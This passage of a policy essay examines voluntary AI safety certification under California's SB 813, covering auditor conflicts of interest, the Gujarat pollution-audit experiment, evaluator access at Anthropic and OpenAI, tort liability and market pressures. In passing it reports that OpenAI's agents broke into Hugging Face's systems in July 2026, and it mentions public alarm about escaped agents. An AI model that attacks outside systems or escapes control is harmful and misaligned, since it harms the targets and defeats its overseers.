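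A government may also be reluctant to carry out its threat to revoke a certifier's licence. Suppose that three of the five leading AI companies use the same certifier. Revoking its licence would immediately expose all three to lawsuits. The government may be using their models, and their shares may make up a large part of people's pensions. The more important a certifier's clients are, the less likely the government is to act against it. A developer that wants a lenient certifier therefore has a reason to choose one with powerful clients.

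American accounting went through something like this. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, of obstructing justice. Andersen, one of five firms that audited nearly all large American companies, gave up auditing, and thousands of clients that had done nothing wrong had to find another auditor. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. That same year KPMG, another of the five, admitted that it had helped clients use fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise to reform instead of indicting it. Many observers thought prosecutors feared that an indictment would leave only three large firms.

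The FTC was similarly lenient with TRUSTe. Besides selling ordinary seals, TRUSTe ran a safe harbour scheme that the FTC had approved under the federal law on children's online privacy. Websites that followed the scheme's rules counted as complying with that law. After the 2014 case, the FTC made TRUSTe keep better records and report more about the scheme, but did not withdraw its approval.

Collective revocation also punishes careful developers. Ball could reply that a careful developer should have chosen a better certifier, and that if careful developers all leave a lax one, only careless clients will remain to be punished. This would work if developers could see how a certifier treated its other clients. They can read its published standards but can't easily tell how strictly it applies them, because a rival's audit is full of trade secrets.

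A better rule might give each client a few months to pass a new audit by another certifier. Careful developers would then have to pay for another audit, but only careless ones would lose their protection. The government would find this rule easier to apply because it would not be exposing several leading companies to lawsuits at once. But the other certifiers would need enough spare staff to audit all the clients quickly, and Fathom expected only a handful of organisations to be capable of the work.

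Kalkar and colleagues suggest milder penalties to use before revocation. An oversight body would review a sample of each certifier's work, including some evaluations picked at random. It could order a certifier to correct minor faults by a deadline or repeat its tests at its own expense, and it could stop giving new work to one with serious or repeated faults. A government would probably use penalties like these more often than revocation, and frequency matters more for deterrence than severity.

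### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make private auditors honest comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required many factories to submit a yearly pollution report from a private auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

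The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They left about half the factories under the old rules and made several changes at once for the rest. They randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in this second group, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to some of these factories and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the back-checks.

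Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, which is mostly soot and dust. The independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory met a limit it was actually breaking. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they became more truthful only where the new rules applied. This suggests that the auditors' incentives caused the false reports, rather than a lack of skill.

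Factories under the new rules also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much factories typically differ from one another. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose if the regulator learned their true emissions.

Because the researchers changed the assignment, payment and checking together, we can't tell how much each contributed. California might get much less than Gujarat did if it adopted only central payment. The back-checks also depended on having a right answer to check against. An engineer can check a reading of chimney dust by measuring it again, but two competent teams might study the same AI model and honestly disagree about how dangerous it is.

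More importantly, the factories could not opt out of their audits, and the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that relied on false reports could leave once auditors became honest. The reforms would still make the certificate more accurate, but they might not make the least safe developers any safer.

### Who pays, and who checks the auditor

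SB 813 lets companies pay their own assessors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but adds some rules. According to the enacted text that GovBuddy reproduces, an IVO may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from a company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The Government Operations Agency must also consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest, does not depend on the companies it assesses for its operations or management, and reaches its conclusions free of their control.

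The ban on payment by result stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a different IVO next year. If an audit costs $2 million and the developer wants one every year, an IVO that criticises it too harshly risks losing $2 million a year, even if the contract contains no improper term. The auditors in Gujarat also favoured the firms they audited without being offered a bonus.

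The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must take account of misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, weak cybersecurity and failure to follow appropriate standards. These grounds are sensible, but someone has to find the evidence, and the act doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the IVO's tests. The IVO's yearly report to the agency and the Legislature must cover its methods, funding and governance, but doesn't have to include the results of its audits. The IVO may redact the report to protect trade secrets or security, although it must describe and justify what it removed as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

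Kalkar and colleagues look for better ways to pay for evaluations in five existing institutions.

| Institution | Where the money comes from | Difficulty in copying it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American company auditors | Fees that public companies and brokers must pay by law | Needs a statute |
| Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order a review of a firm by a "skilled person" | The firm under review, even when the regulator picks the reviewer | Needs a regulator that can give the order |
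| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over deleted posts | An irrevocable trust that began with $130 million from Meta | Depends on Meta to keep refilling it |
| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Fees from member brands on a sliding scale | Covers only brands that sign |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The American government and the car industry jointly | Must keep its funders away from its reviewers |

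Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fund on the first model. An administrator would collect fees from AI companies, choose an evaluator for each job and pay the evaluator as it completed agreed stages. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose a friendlier one. Part of the fund would be set aside for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. This is close to the system that worked in Gujarat, which also had back-checks.

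A voluntary scheme could copy everything except the requirement to take part. Developers that joined would pay into the fund and accept whichever certifier the fund assigned. Certificates would be more reliable, but the scheme would be smaller because developers hoping for a lenient certifier would stay out. I expect most of those that joined would already be fairly careful.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also calls for oversight of auditors. It proposes a nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to the body's standards. It also proposes standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The paper's 48 authors include Ball and employees of Fathom and of several organisations that evaluate AI, though not all of them endorse every claim in it.

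### What an evaluator may see

An honest certifier can still be wrong if the developer shows it too little. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much confidence people should have in the conclusions. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, it relies less on the company's word and examines the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

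Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The second level uses more confidential information, relies less on the company's own statements and looks more broadly at company-wide risks. The third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only the fourth would allow an auditor to rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

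A safe harbour based on today's audits would therefore depend partly on the developer's word. That reliance may be acceptable when a company wants to find its own mistakes, but it is much less acceptable when the company has joined for legal cover.

An evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit, shows what outside testing before a release can involve. METR studied whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. In its September summary, METR (2026) explains that it had access for ten business days and tested the model on five tasks. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic had met any threshold in the company's own policies, so the exercise was useful research but far from certification.

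Ten days before METR published that summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon agreed to do the same. These "embedded" evaluators come closer than anything so far to the thorough examination a certifier would need, but neither company gets any legal protection from them.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, but says the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that independent evaluators should have no other significant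 commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture doesn't obviously meet this standard, since in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to sell Claude to large companies.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives and is funding its own work inside Anthropic, but AFP reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Changing who pays would not settle this objection. Kalkar and colleagues note that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and that many of them share friends, professional networks and opinions with the models' developers.

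METR's access to Anthropic is unusually good. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it will generally try to share those details when they really matter. The six can't share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

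Anthropic compares the certifiers to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't refuse examiners or choose which ones it gets.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it was still finalising its contracts, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

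### What it may publish

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. One existing contract seen by Reuters prevented an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

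By 15 October, Anthropic had settled on three levels of access for evaluators. Those on the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, started at this level by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the second level see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR is on the third level, with similar publication rights and an employee's access.

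A certifier could not do its job at the first level, where it would need the developer's permission to publish, because the public might hear about the passes but never the failures. The other levels are much better, but redactions can still remove most of what a reader needs.

In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the researchers could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the public has to trust METR's judgement more than it ideally should.

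Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He also said that this study was separate from the embedded programme. His argument for the redactions is reasonable, but a company could also use it to hide embarrassing evidence, and readers could not tell the difference.

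Evaluators may also censor themselves. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two groups stood by their findings but acknowledged, Reuters reports, that fear of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, though they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

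METR faces this pressure even though it doesn't take the companies' money. An evaluator needs access to do its work, and in a voluntary system the company can deny it access next time. A rule about fees, like the one in SB 813, doesn't address the threat of losing access.

None of this has stopped METR from criticising Anthropic publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey that Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. Such public criticism is better evidence of independence than any contract. But METR depends on donors and its reputation for candour, while a commercial certifier would depend on its clients.

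Kalkar and colleagues propose a good way to reduce the conflict with trade secrets. A public oversight body would receive the full report, including the confidential parts, and the public would get a shorter statement of the evaluation's result, scope and limitations. Someone outside the company could then judge whether a redaction protected a secret or hid a problem. The company could dispute a finding, but an unresolved dispute would stay on the record.

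### Certifying a model that keeps changing

Even a certifier with good incentives and full access can report only what its methods can detect. Brundage and colleagues also warn that some of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change their models and the software around them and people find new uses for both. They want every finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

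Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between a leading laboratory's releases at about two months. At that rate, a laboratory would make about six releases between the annual audits Ball proposes. Ball suggests certifying the company instead of the model, which helps because a company's procedures change more slowly than its products. But a company can follow the same procedures for a new model that is much more dangerous than the old one.

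The tests also have trouble keeping up with the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the capabilities METR studies are getting harder to measure. Test results may not carry over to ordinary use either. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results tell us much beyond the settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a product built around it, and then to several AI agents working together. The attack on Hugging Face was carried out by several agents working together.

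Experts can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that the danger from automated AI research was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other confidential data, so a lack of information doesn't explain the disagreement. According to Infobae, METR estimated in a separate study that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If a certificate had required a factor below 2, an honest certifier could not have said whether Anthropic qualified.

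In such cases, Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report that it has too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise, a company could withhold information and benefit from the doubt. A safe harbour would have to treat such a report as a failure, or developers would gain protection by being hard to assess.

Certifiers can answer narrower questions with more confidence, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, who can copy a model's weights, whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts, and whether staff fixed the problems that earlier tests revealed. These facts are useful in a negligence case because they bear directly on whether the developer took reasonable care. A certificate of careful conduct could therefore be accurate, and deserve some weight in court, even if nobody can certify that the model won't cause a disaster.

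But customers and legislators may not notice the difference. SB 813 requires the agency to state on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system, but many more people will probably see a developer's advertisement for its "independently verified" model.

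## How voluntary standards can bind developers that never joined

Even a certificate that covers only a developer's conduct can affect developers that never apply for one. Once a certifier publishes its standard, courts can compare any developer's conduct with it, insurers and customers can insist on it, and the public can ask why some companies won't submit to it. If these pressures are strong enough, dangerous developers that stay out will have to meet much of the standard anyway.

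### The tugs without radios

The legal part of this argument relies heavily on *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), a federal appeals court opinion about two tugs. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were heading from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York, each towing three coal barges. According to the opinion, they passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge. The owners of the barges and the coal blamed the tugs.

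Whitney's *Case brief*, a teaching document, includes the opinion's passage on radios. A weather report that morning had predicted increasing winds, and four other tows took shelter that afternoon after receiving it or a similar one. An evening report predicted worse weather. The tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* heard neither report because their only radios, which belonged to the crews, were not working. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could say it had followed the practice of most of the trade.

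Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable. He wrote that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must decide what care requires. A good radio cost little, was fairly reliable and offered a tow great protection.

Hand found "no custom at all" about radios, since only some tugs had them. It was enough that some owners had thought a radio necessary, because they were right "and the others too slack". He therefore did not need the rule that lawyers usually quote the case for, that an entire industry can be negligent.

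This narrower reasoning is more useful to supporters of voluntary certification. If a handful of developers were certified, a court could treat them like the one line that supplied radios and hold all other developers to their practices.

Courts have applied the case beyond tugs. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* lists a 1999 Ohio appeals court decision that quoted it in litigation over a train derailment and a 2000 New York federal court decision that quoted it in a dispute involving a trucker's temperature instructions.

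### What a court could do with an AI standard

Courts generally treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, even if the company never agreed to them, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

Suppose three certified developers have a filter that stops their models from posing as tradesmen, because their certifier requires one. A fourth developer, outside the scheme, has no filter. A swindler uses its model to pose as a heating engineer, and Ana's house burns down as a result. If Ana sues, she can show the jury the standard, the three companies that meet it and the low price of the filter. The jury will have little sympathy for the defense that the fourth developer never joined the scheme.

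The threat of such a case could lead an outsider to take more care before anyone is hurt. Developer B, the invented company with $3 billion in assets, could cut its yearly risk of causing a disaster from 1% to 0.4% by taking extra care. Suppose reasonable care is vague, so courts would hold it liable for half of the disasters it caused without the extra care and a fifth of those it caused with it. Its expected liability would be $15 million a year without the extra care and $2.4 million with it, so it would spend up to $12.6 million a year on that care.

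Now suppose a certifier publishes a clear standard and courts start to rely on it. Developer B would lose 90% of lawsuits if it fell short of the standard and 5% if it met it. Its expected liability would fall from $27 million to $0.6 million if it took the required care, so it would spend up to $26.4 million on that care. If the care cost $20 million, the standard would make Developer B safer even though it never joined the scheme, paid for an audit or received any legal protection. If the care cost $40 million, as in the original example, Developer B still wouldn't take it.

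The strongest argument for voluntary standards is that they can bind developers that never joined. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans and colleagues claim that voluntary AI standards, including NIST's risk framework, already carry legal force because American courts ask what was reasonable, not merely what was common. They are right that this needs no new statute. But "legal force" overstates the effect of standards that a jury may weigh and reject, and the tug case had several features that AI cases often lack.

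It is easy to check whether a tug has a working radio, but harder to say which precautions NIST's framework requires. The framework asks organisations to identify, measure and manage their risks but leaves most of the details to them, so a developer could follow it and still have no filter for fake tradesmen. A certifier's standard would be more useful to Ana if it named particular precautions. Until such a standard exists, courts will probably draw on several sources to decide what reasonable care means, as the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights predicts. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the meaning could differ between states, as it has for gun manufacturers sued over mass shootings.

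Ana also has to show that the missing precaution caused her loss. The owners of the coal could point to four other tows that had sheltered from the same storm. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that if someone uses AI to steal a person's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model it was.

Lawsuits that don't settle can also take years or even decades. By the time a court ruled that developers should have followed a 2026 standard, the models it described would be long obsolete. Settlements cost money, so the fear of them may influence a developer sooner, but other developers can't learn from them what care the law requires.

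Plaintiffs can already use a more specific kind of voluntary standard, the one a company wrote for itself. An anonymous San Francisco resident's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that the company's nonprofit parent was responsible for publishing its official "Model Specifications", which set policies for its models. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that plaintiffs may cite a company's internal policies and public statements as evidence of the care it owed. The firm still advises companies to have AI policies, as long as the policies are realistic and the company follows them.

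Holding developers to their own promises works well against a company that breaks them, but it gives a developer outside the certification scheme a reason to promise as little as possible. A certifier's standard would avoid this problem because a developer's conduct could be compared with the standard even if the developer had promised nothing.

A statute would help plaintiffs more than any voluntary standard. When a company breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, a doctrine called negligence per se. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, the plaintiff in *Winters v. OpenAI*, one of the coordinated ChatGPT suits, relies on this doctrine under California law.

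Ramakrishnan also thinks a plaintiff should reach a jury without further proof that the developer was careless if a model behaves much as a criminal would, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect. A well-known certification standard might help show what people can expect. This rule would apply to every developer, certified or not, but courts would have to adopt it first.

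A lax standard could make uncertified developers less careful. If certifiers compete for clients by requiring little, a developer that stays out can tell the jury that even its certified rivals don't take the precaution it skipped. Hand's rule lets the jury reject this argument, but the argument would still be stronger than if no standard existed.

### Insurers

Insurers can spread a standard faster than courts because they can require it before anything goes wrong. They did this with electricity. In the 1890s, faulty wiring was causing fires that insurers had to pay for. William Henry Merrill, an engineer who had inspected electrical equipment at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, persuaded insurers to fund a testing laboratory, which opened in 1894 and became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

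UL's approval gradually became hard to avoid. Insurers preferred buildings with approved equipment, cities adopted electrical codes that relied on it, and large shops became reluctant to stock products without it. Even today, no general federal law requires a UL mark on a toaster, but a manufacturer without one, or an equivalent mark from another laboratory, will struggle to sell to big retailers. The federal government eventually required many kinds of electrical equipment in workplaces to be certified by a recognised laboratory.

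The insurers that supported UL also paid for fire damage, so a lax test would have cost them money. Fires were also common enough for insurers to learn which equipment caused them. Neither condition holds for AI catastrophes. Insurers have no record of past catastrophes to show which precautions work, and those that exclude AI losses from their policies have no reason to ask about precautions.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, is trying to repeat UL's success by combining a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. This could plausibly improve the behaviour of a business that sells AI customer-service agents, since it may need insurance to win contracts. It is much less likely to affect a frontier laboratory that can pay ordinary claims itself and knows that no insurer will cover the worst ones.

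### Large customers

A large customer can demand a certificate as a condition of doing business. In the earlier example, Developer B would lose $16.8 million a year by joining the scheme. A single contract that earned it more than that would be enough to make joining worthwhile, if the customer would otherwise go elsewhere.

A supplier may look for the easiest way to satisfy the customer. Kellogg required an outside audit of one of its suppliers, the Peanut Corporation of America, and the supplier hired the auditor. In 2008 the auditor rated the supplier's Georgia plant "superior". Salmonella from the company's products killed nine people over the following months. Nestlé had earlier sent its own inspectors to the company's plants and refused to buy from it.

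Kellogg and Nestlé both had their brands at stake, but only Nestlé did its own inspection. Most businesses that buy AI could not do the same, because they have no one who can evaluate a frontier model. They will have to rely on a certificate, and those that only need one to show their lawyers or insurer may not question it much.

Customers also care mainly about their own losses. A bank may insist that a model keep its clients' data secret, but it has little reason to pay a developer more for containing its experimental models well. And it has no influence over a developer that releases its model's weights for anyone to download, because there is no contract through which the bank could make demands.

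### Governments as customers

Governments buy a lot of software and, unlike a bank, can choose to take harm to strangers into account when they do. The US federal government already uses its buying power to influence security in cloud computing. Under FedRAMP, a programme that began in 2011, a company that wants to store federal data on its servers must usually obtain a security authorisation first. A private assessor, which the company typically pays, does much of the checking. A company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore the programme, but the biggest cloud companies can't easily give up such a large customer.

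In its analysis of the March 2025 text of SB 813, the Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of consumers, businesses that deploy AI and "government procurement officers" might be enough of a reward for certification. Developers would then have a reason to join without a liability protection that weakens the claims of people they injure.

The enacted text of SB 813, which GovBuddy reproduces, doesn't tell state agencies to prefer verified systems. California came close to a stricter rule in 2024, when the Legislature passed SB 892, which would have stopped state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the technology department had adopted a purchasing standard for them. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would delay modernising the state's computers and make important projects more expensive.

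His objection points to the main weakness of this approach, which is that a government that refuses uncertified products has to go without them. It may be least willing to do that when only one or two companies make what it needs. The rule would then put the least pressure on the developers with the most capable models.

### When silence counts as bad news

Customers may draw conclusions about a developer without a certificate even if none of them demands one. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if a company can prove its quality at no cost, buyers should treat its silence as a bad sign. Every company except the worst then has a reason to prove its quality.

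In a hypothetical example, three developers each sell a product to hospitals. The hospitals would pay $9 million for the safest product, $6 million for the middling one and $3 million for the least safe, but they can't tell which is which. A certifier will reveal a product's true safety for free.

| | True value | Price if nobody is certified | Price once the safest is certified | Price once the middling one is too |
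|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | $9m | $6m | $9m | $9m |
| Middling | $6m | $6m | $4.5m | $6m |
| Least safe | $3m | $6m | $4.5m | $3m |

At first, hospitals pay each of the three developers $6 million, the average value of their products. The safest developer then gets a certificate so that it can charge $9 million. Hospitals now know that the other two products are worth $4.5 million on average, so the middle developer also gets a certificate to avoid being paid that lower price. Hospitals can then infer that the remaining developer is the least safe, and they pay it only $3 million. Although it never joined the scheme, it has lost half its revenue and would now profit from becoming safer.

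The argument fails if certificates are expensive. If each one costs $2 million, the safest developer still gains by buying one, but the middling developer would be left with $4 million, less than the $4.5 million it earns without one. The least safe developer then looks the same as the middling one, because neither has a certificate. If a certificate costs more than $3 million, nobody buys one. These amounts include anything that makes certification unpleasant, such as delays and showing trade secrets to outsiders.

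Disclosure can also increase a developer's legal risk. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that a company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to plaintiffs, regulators and competitors, while a rival that says little avoids this exposure. A developer may therefore have good legal reasons to stay silent, and customers who know this can't infer much from its silence.

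Buyers may also overlook a missing certificate. Suppose certificates are free, but half the hospitals infer nothing from a missing one and keep paying $6 million. The least safe developer would then earn an average of $4.5 million for a product worth $3 million, and it would have much less reason to improve.

People do seem to be too trusting when others withhold information. In 2021, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published laboratory experiments in which one player could reveal a number to another or keep it secret. Players tended to hide low numbers, and the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

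The economist Alan Mathios found something similar in shops. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, every low-fat salad dressing he studied had one, and most of the fattier dressings did not. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of the market, so many shoppers had apparently not realised that an unlabelled dressing was likely to be fatty, or had underestimated how fatty it was.

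Even professionals find AI hard to judge. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital. Nearly three-quarters agreed that companies with better responsible AI practices were likely to be more successful financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare this to a used-car market in which buyers can't recognise a good car and so won't pay extra for one. They sensibly conclude that AI needs independent certificates, but these will help only if buyers learn to tell strict ones from lax ones.

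The most serious problem for public safety is that buyers bear only some of the harm. The hospitals in the example pay more for safety because their own patients are at risk. But a swindler who buys access to a model to rob Ana would rather have one with weak safeguards, so a missing certificate attracts him.

Employees, investors and other customers might still avoid a developer whose products hurt strangers. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon did the same. This fits the idea that one developer's openness puts pressure on its rivals to be open too. But Anthropic made its promise amid public alarm about escaped agents, and we can't tell how much of OpenAI's response was due to competition.

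California's scheme is also too new for a missing certificate to mean anything. The act gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how organisations can apply to become IVOs, and the earlier target in the governor's order is May 2027. No developer has an IVO's approval yet. If IVOs later refuse to assess some kinds of product, or charge more than a start-up can afford, the lack of a certificate may be due more to the certifiers than to the developer.

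### When the minimum becomes the maximum

A standard can also hold back careful developers. Suppose the certificate in the hospital example shows only whether a product passed, and the middling developer's product passes. Hospitals would pay $7.5 million for any certified product, the average of $9 million and $6 million. The safest developer would then earn nothing extra for being safer than the middling one. If the extra safety costs money, the safest developer will be tempted to drop it, and certified products will end up worth only $6 million.

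The Judiciary Committee feared an outcome like this when it wrote that SB 813 set a ceiling for AI safety. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe the same danger in regulation generally, including compulsory rules, where companies concentrate on meeting the minimum and nobody rewards them for doing better. The danger is therefore a reason to design certificates carefully, but not to prefer compulsory standards to voluntary ones.

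One remedy is to award different grades of certification. In June 2026, SB 813 had two tiers of standards, and the upper tier would have given the safest developer a credential to show hospitals. The Legislature removed both tiers in August.

Another remedy is to leave the courts free to require more than the certificate does. Under Hand's rule, a developer that met every requirement of its certificate could still be held liable if it ignored a cheap and obvious precaution. An affirmative defence like the one in the March 2025 bill would prevent a court from holding a certified developer liable on that ground. A strong safe harbour therefore makes it more likely that certified developers will do only what the certificate requires.

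The standard itself influences outsiders, and a government can publish one without protecting anyone from lawsuits. A safe harbour helps only by persuading more companies to adopt the standard, which makes it better evidence of what a reasonable developer does. But in the tug case, the example of one towing line was enough, and that line had needed no such encouragement.

### Whether SB 813 weakens the route through the courts

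The enacted SB 813 doesn't establish liability "solely" for failing to meet a standard, so Ana can't win by proving only that the developer fell short of one, though that would rarely have been enough even without this provision.

The act makes a completed audit relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't mention a missing one. A developer without an audit could argue that the Legislature chose its words deliberately and meant juries to hear only about audits that took place. It could add that the act expressly lets companies go without an audit, so a jury should not hold that choice against the developer.

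This argument is weak when applied to the standard itself, because nothing in the act requires courts to ignore industry standards. Ana can base her complaint on the missing filter rather than the missing audit, and use the standard to show that other companies thought a filter necessary. The argument is stronger against a plaintiff who relies only on the missing audit, because a developer could take every precaution in the standard without paying anyone to check.

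The act is vague about which standards count, which may be a bigger obstacle, but a plaintiff can still use standards from ISO, NIST or a private certifier.

### Voluntary standards in place of laws

A voluntary scheme could do more harm than good if it persuaded legislators that they didn't need to act. This may have happened with online privacy. In 1999 the FTC told Congress that legislation was not yet appropriate, partly because industry programmes such as TRUSTe's were making progress. In 2000, after finding that only about 8% of a random sample of busy commercial websites displayed a privacy seal, it asked Congress for a law. Twenty-five years later, Congress had still not enacted a general privacy law for businesses.

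The delay had other causes, including opposition from businesses and a change of leadership at the FTC. But the seals gave legislators a respectable reason to wait, even though most websites had no seal. An AI scheme that enrolled a few famous laboratories could also give legislators a reason to wait, and the developers that never joined would benefit most from the delay.

Voluntary standards have not displaced compulsory rules in California so far. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and SB 892 before anyone introduced SB 813, so the voluntary scheme can't have displaced either of them. Nine days after he signed SB 813, he asked for recommendations on compulsory oversight. Voluntary standards can also lead to laws, as they did when California required large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that several of them already had.

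California's experience doesn't clearly show whether voluntary schemes delay laws, because the attacks by escaped agents probably encouraged the November recommendations more than SB 813 discouraged them. Developers also can't yet cite an IVO's approval as a reason to reject compulsory testing, because California hasn't designated any IVOs.

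## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

The best evidence on what voluntary certification achieves comes from other industries. Two American laws already offer companies legal protection in return for meeting a security standard, which is the central exchange in the 2025 versions of SB 813, and neither law penalises companies that decline. Researchers have much better data on voluntary programmes to cut pollution, but most of those programmes offered companies little more than good publicity.

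### Liability after a terrorist attack

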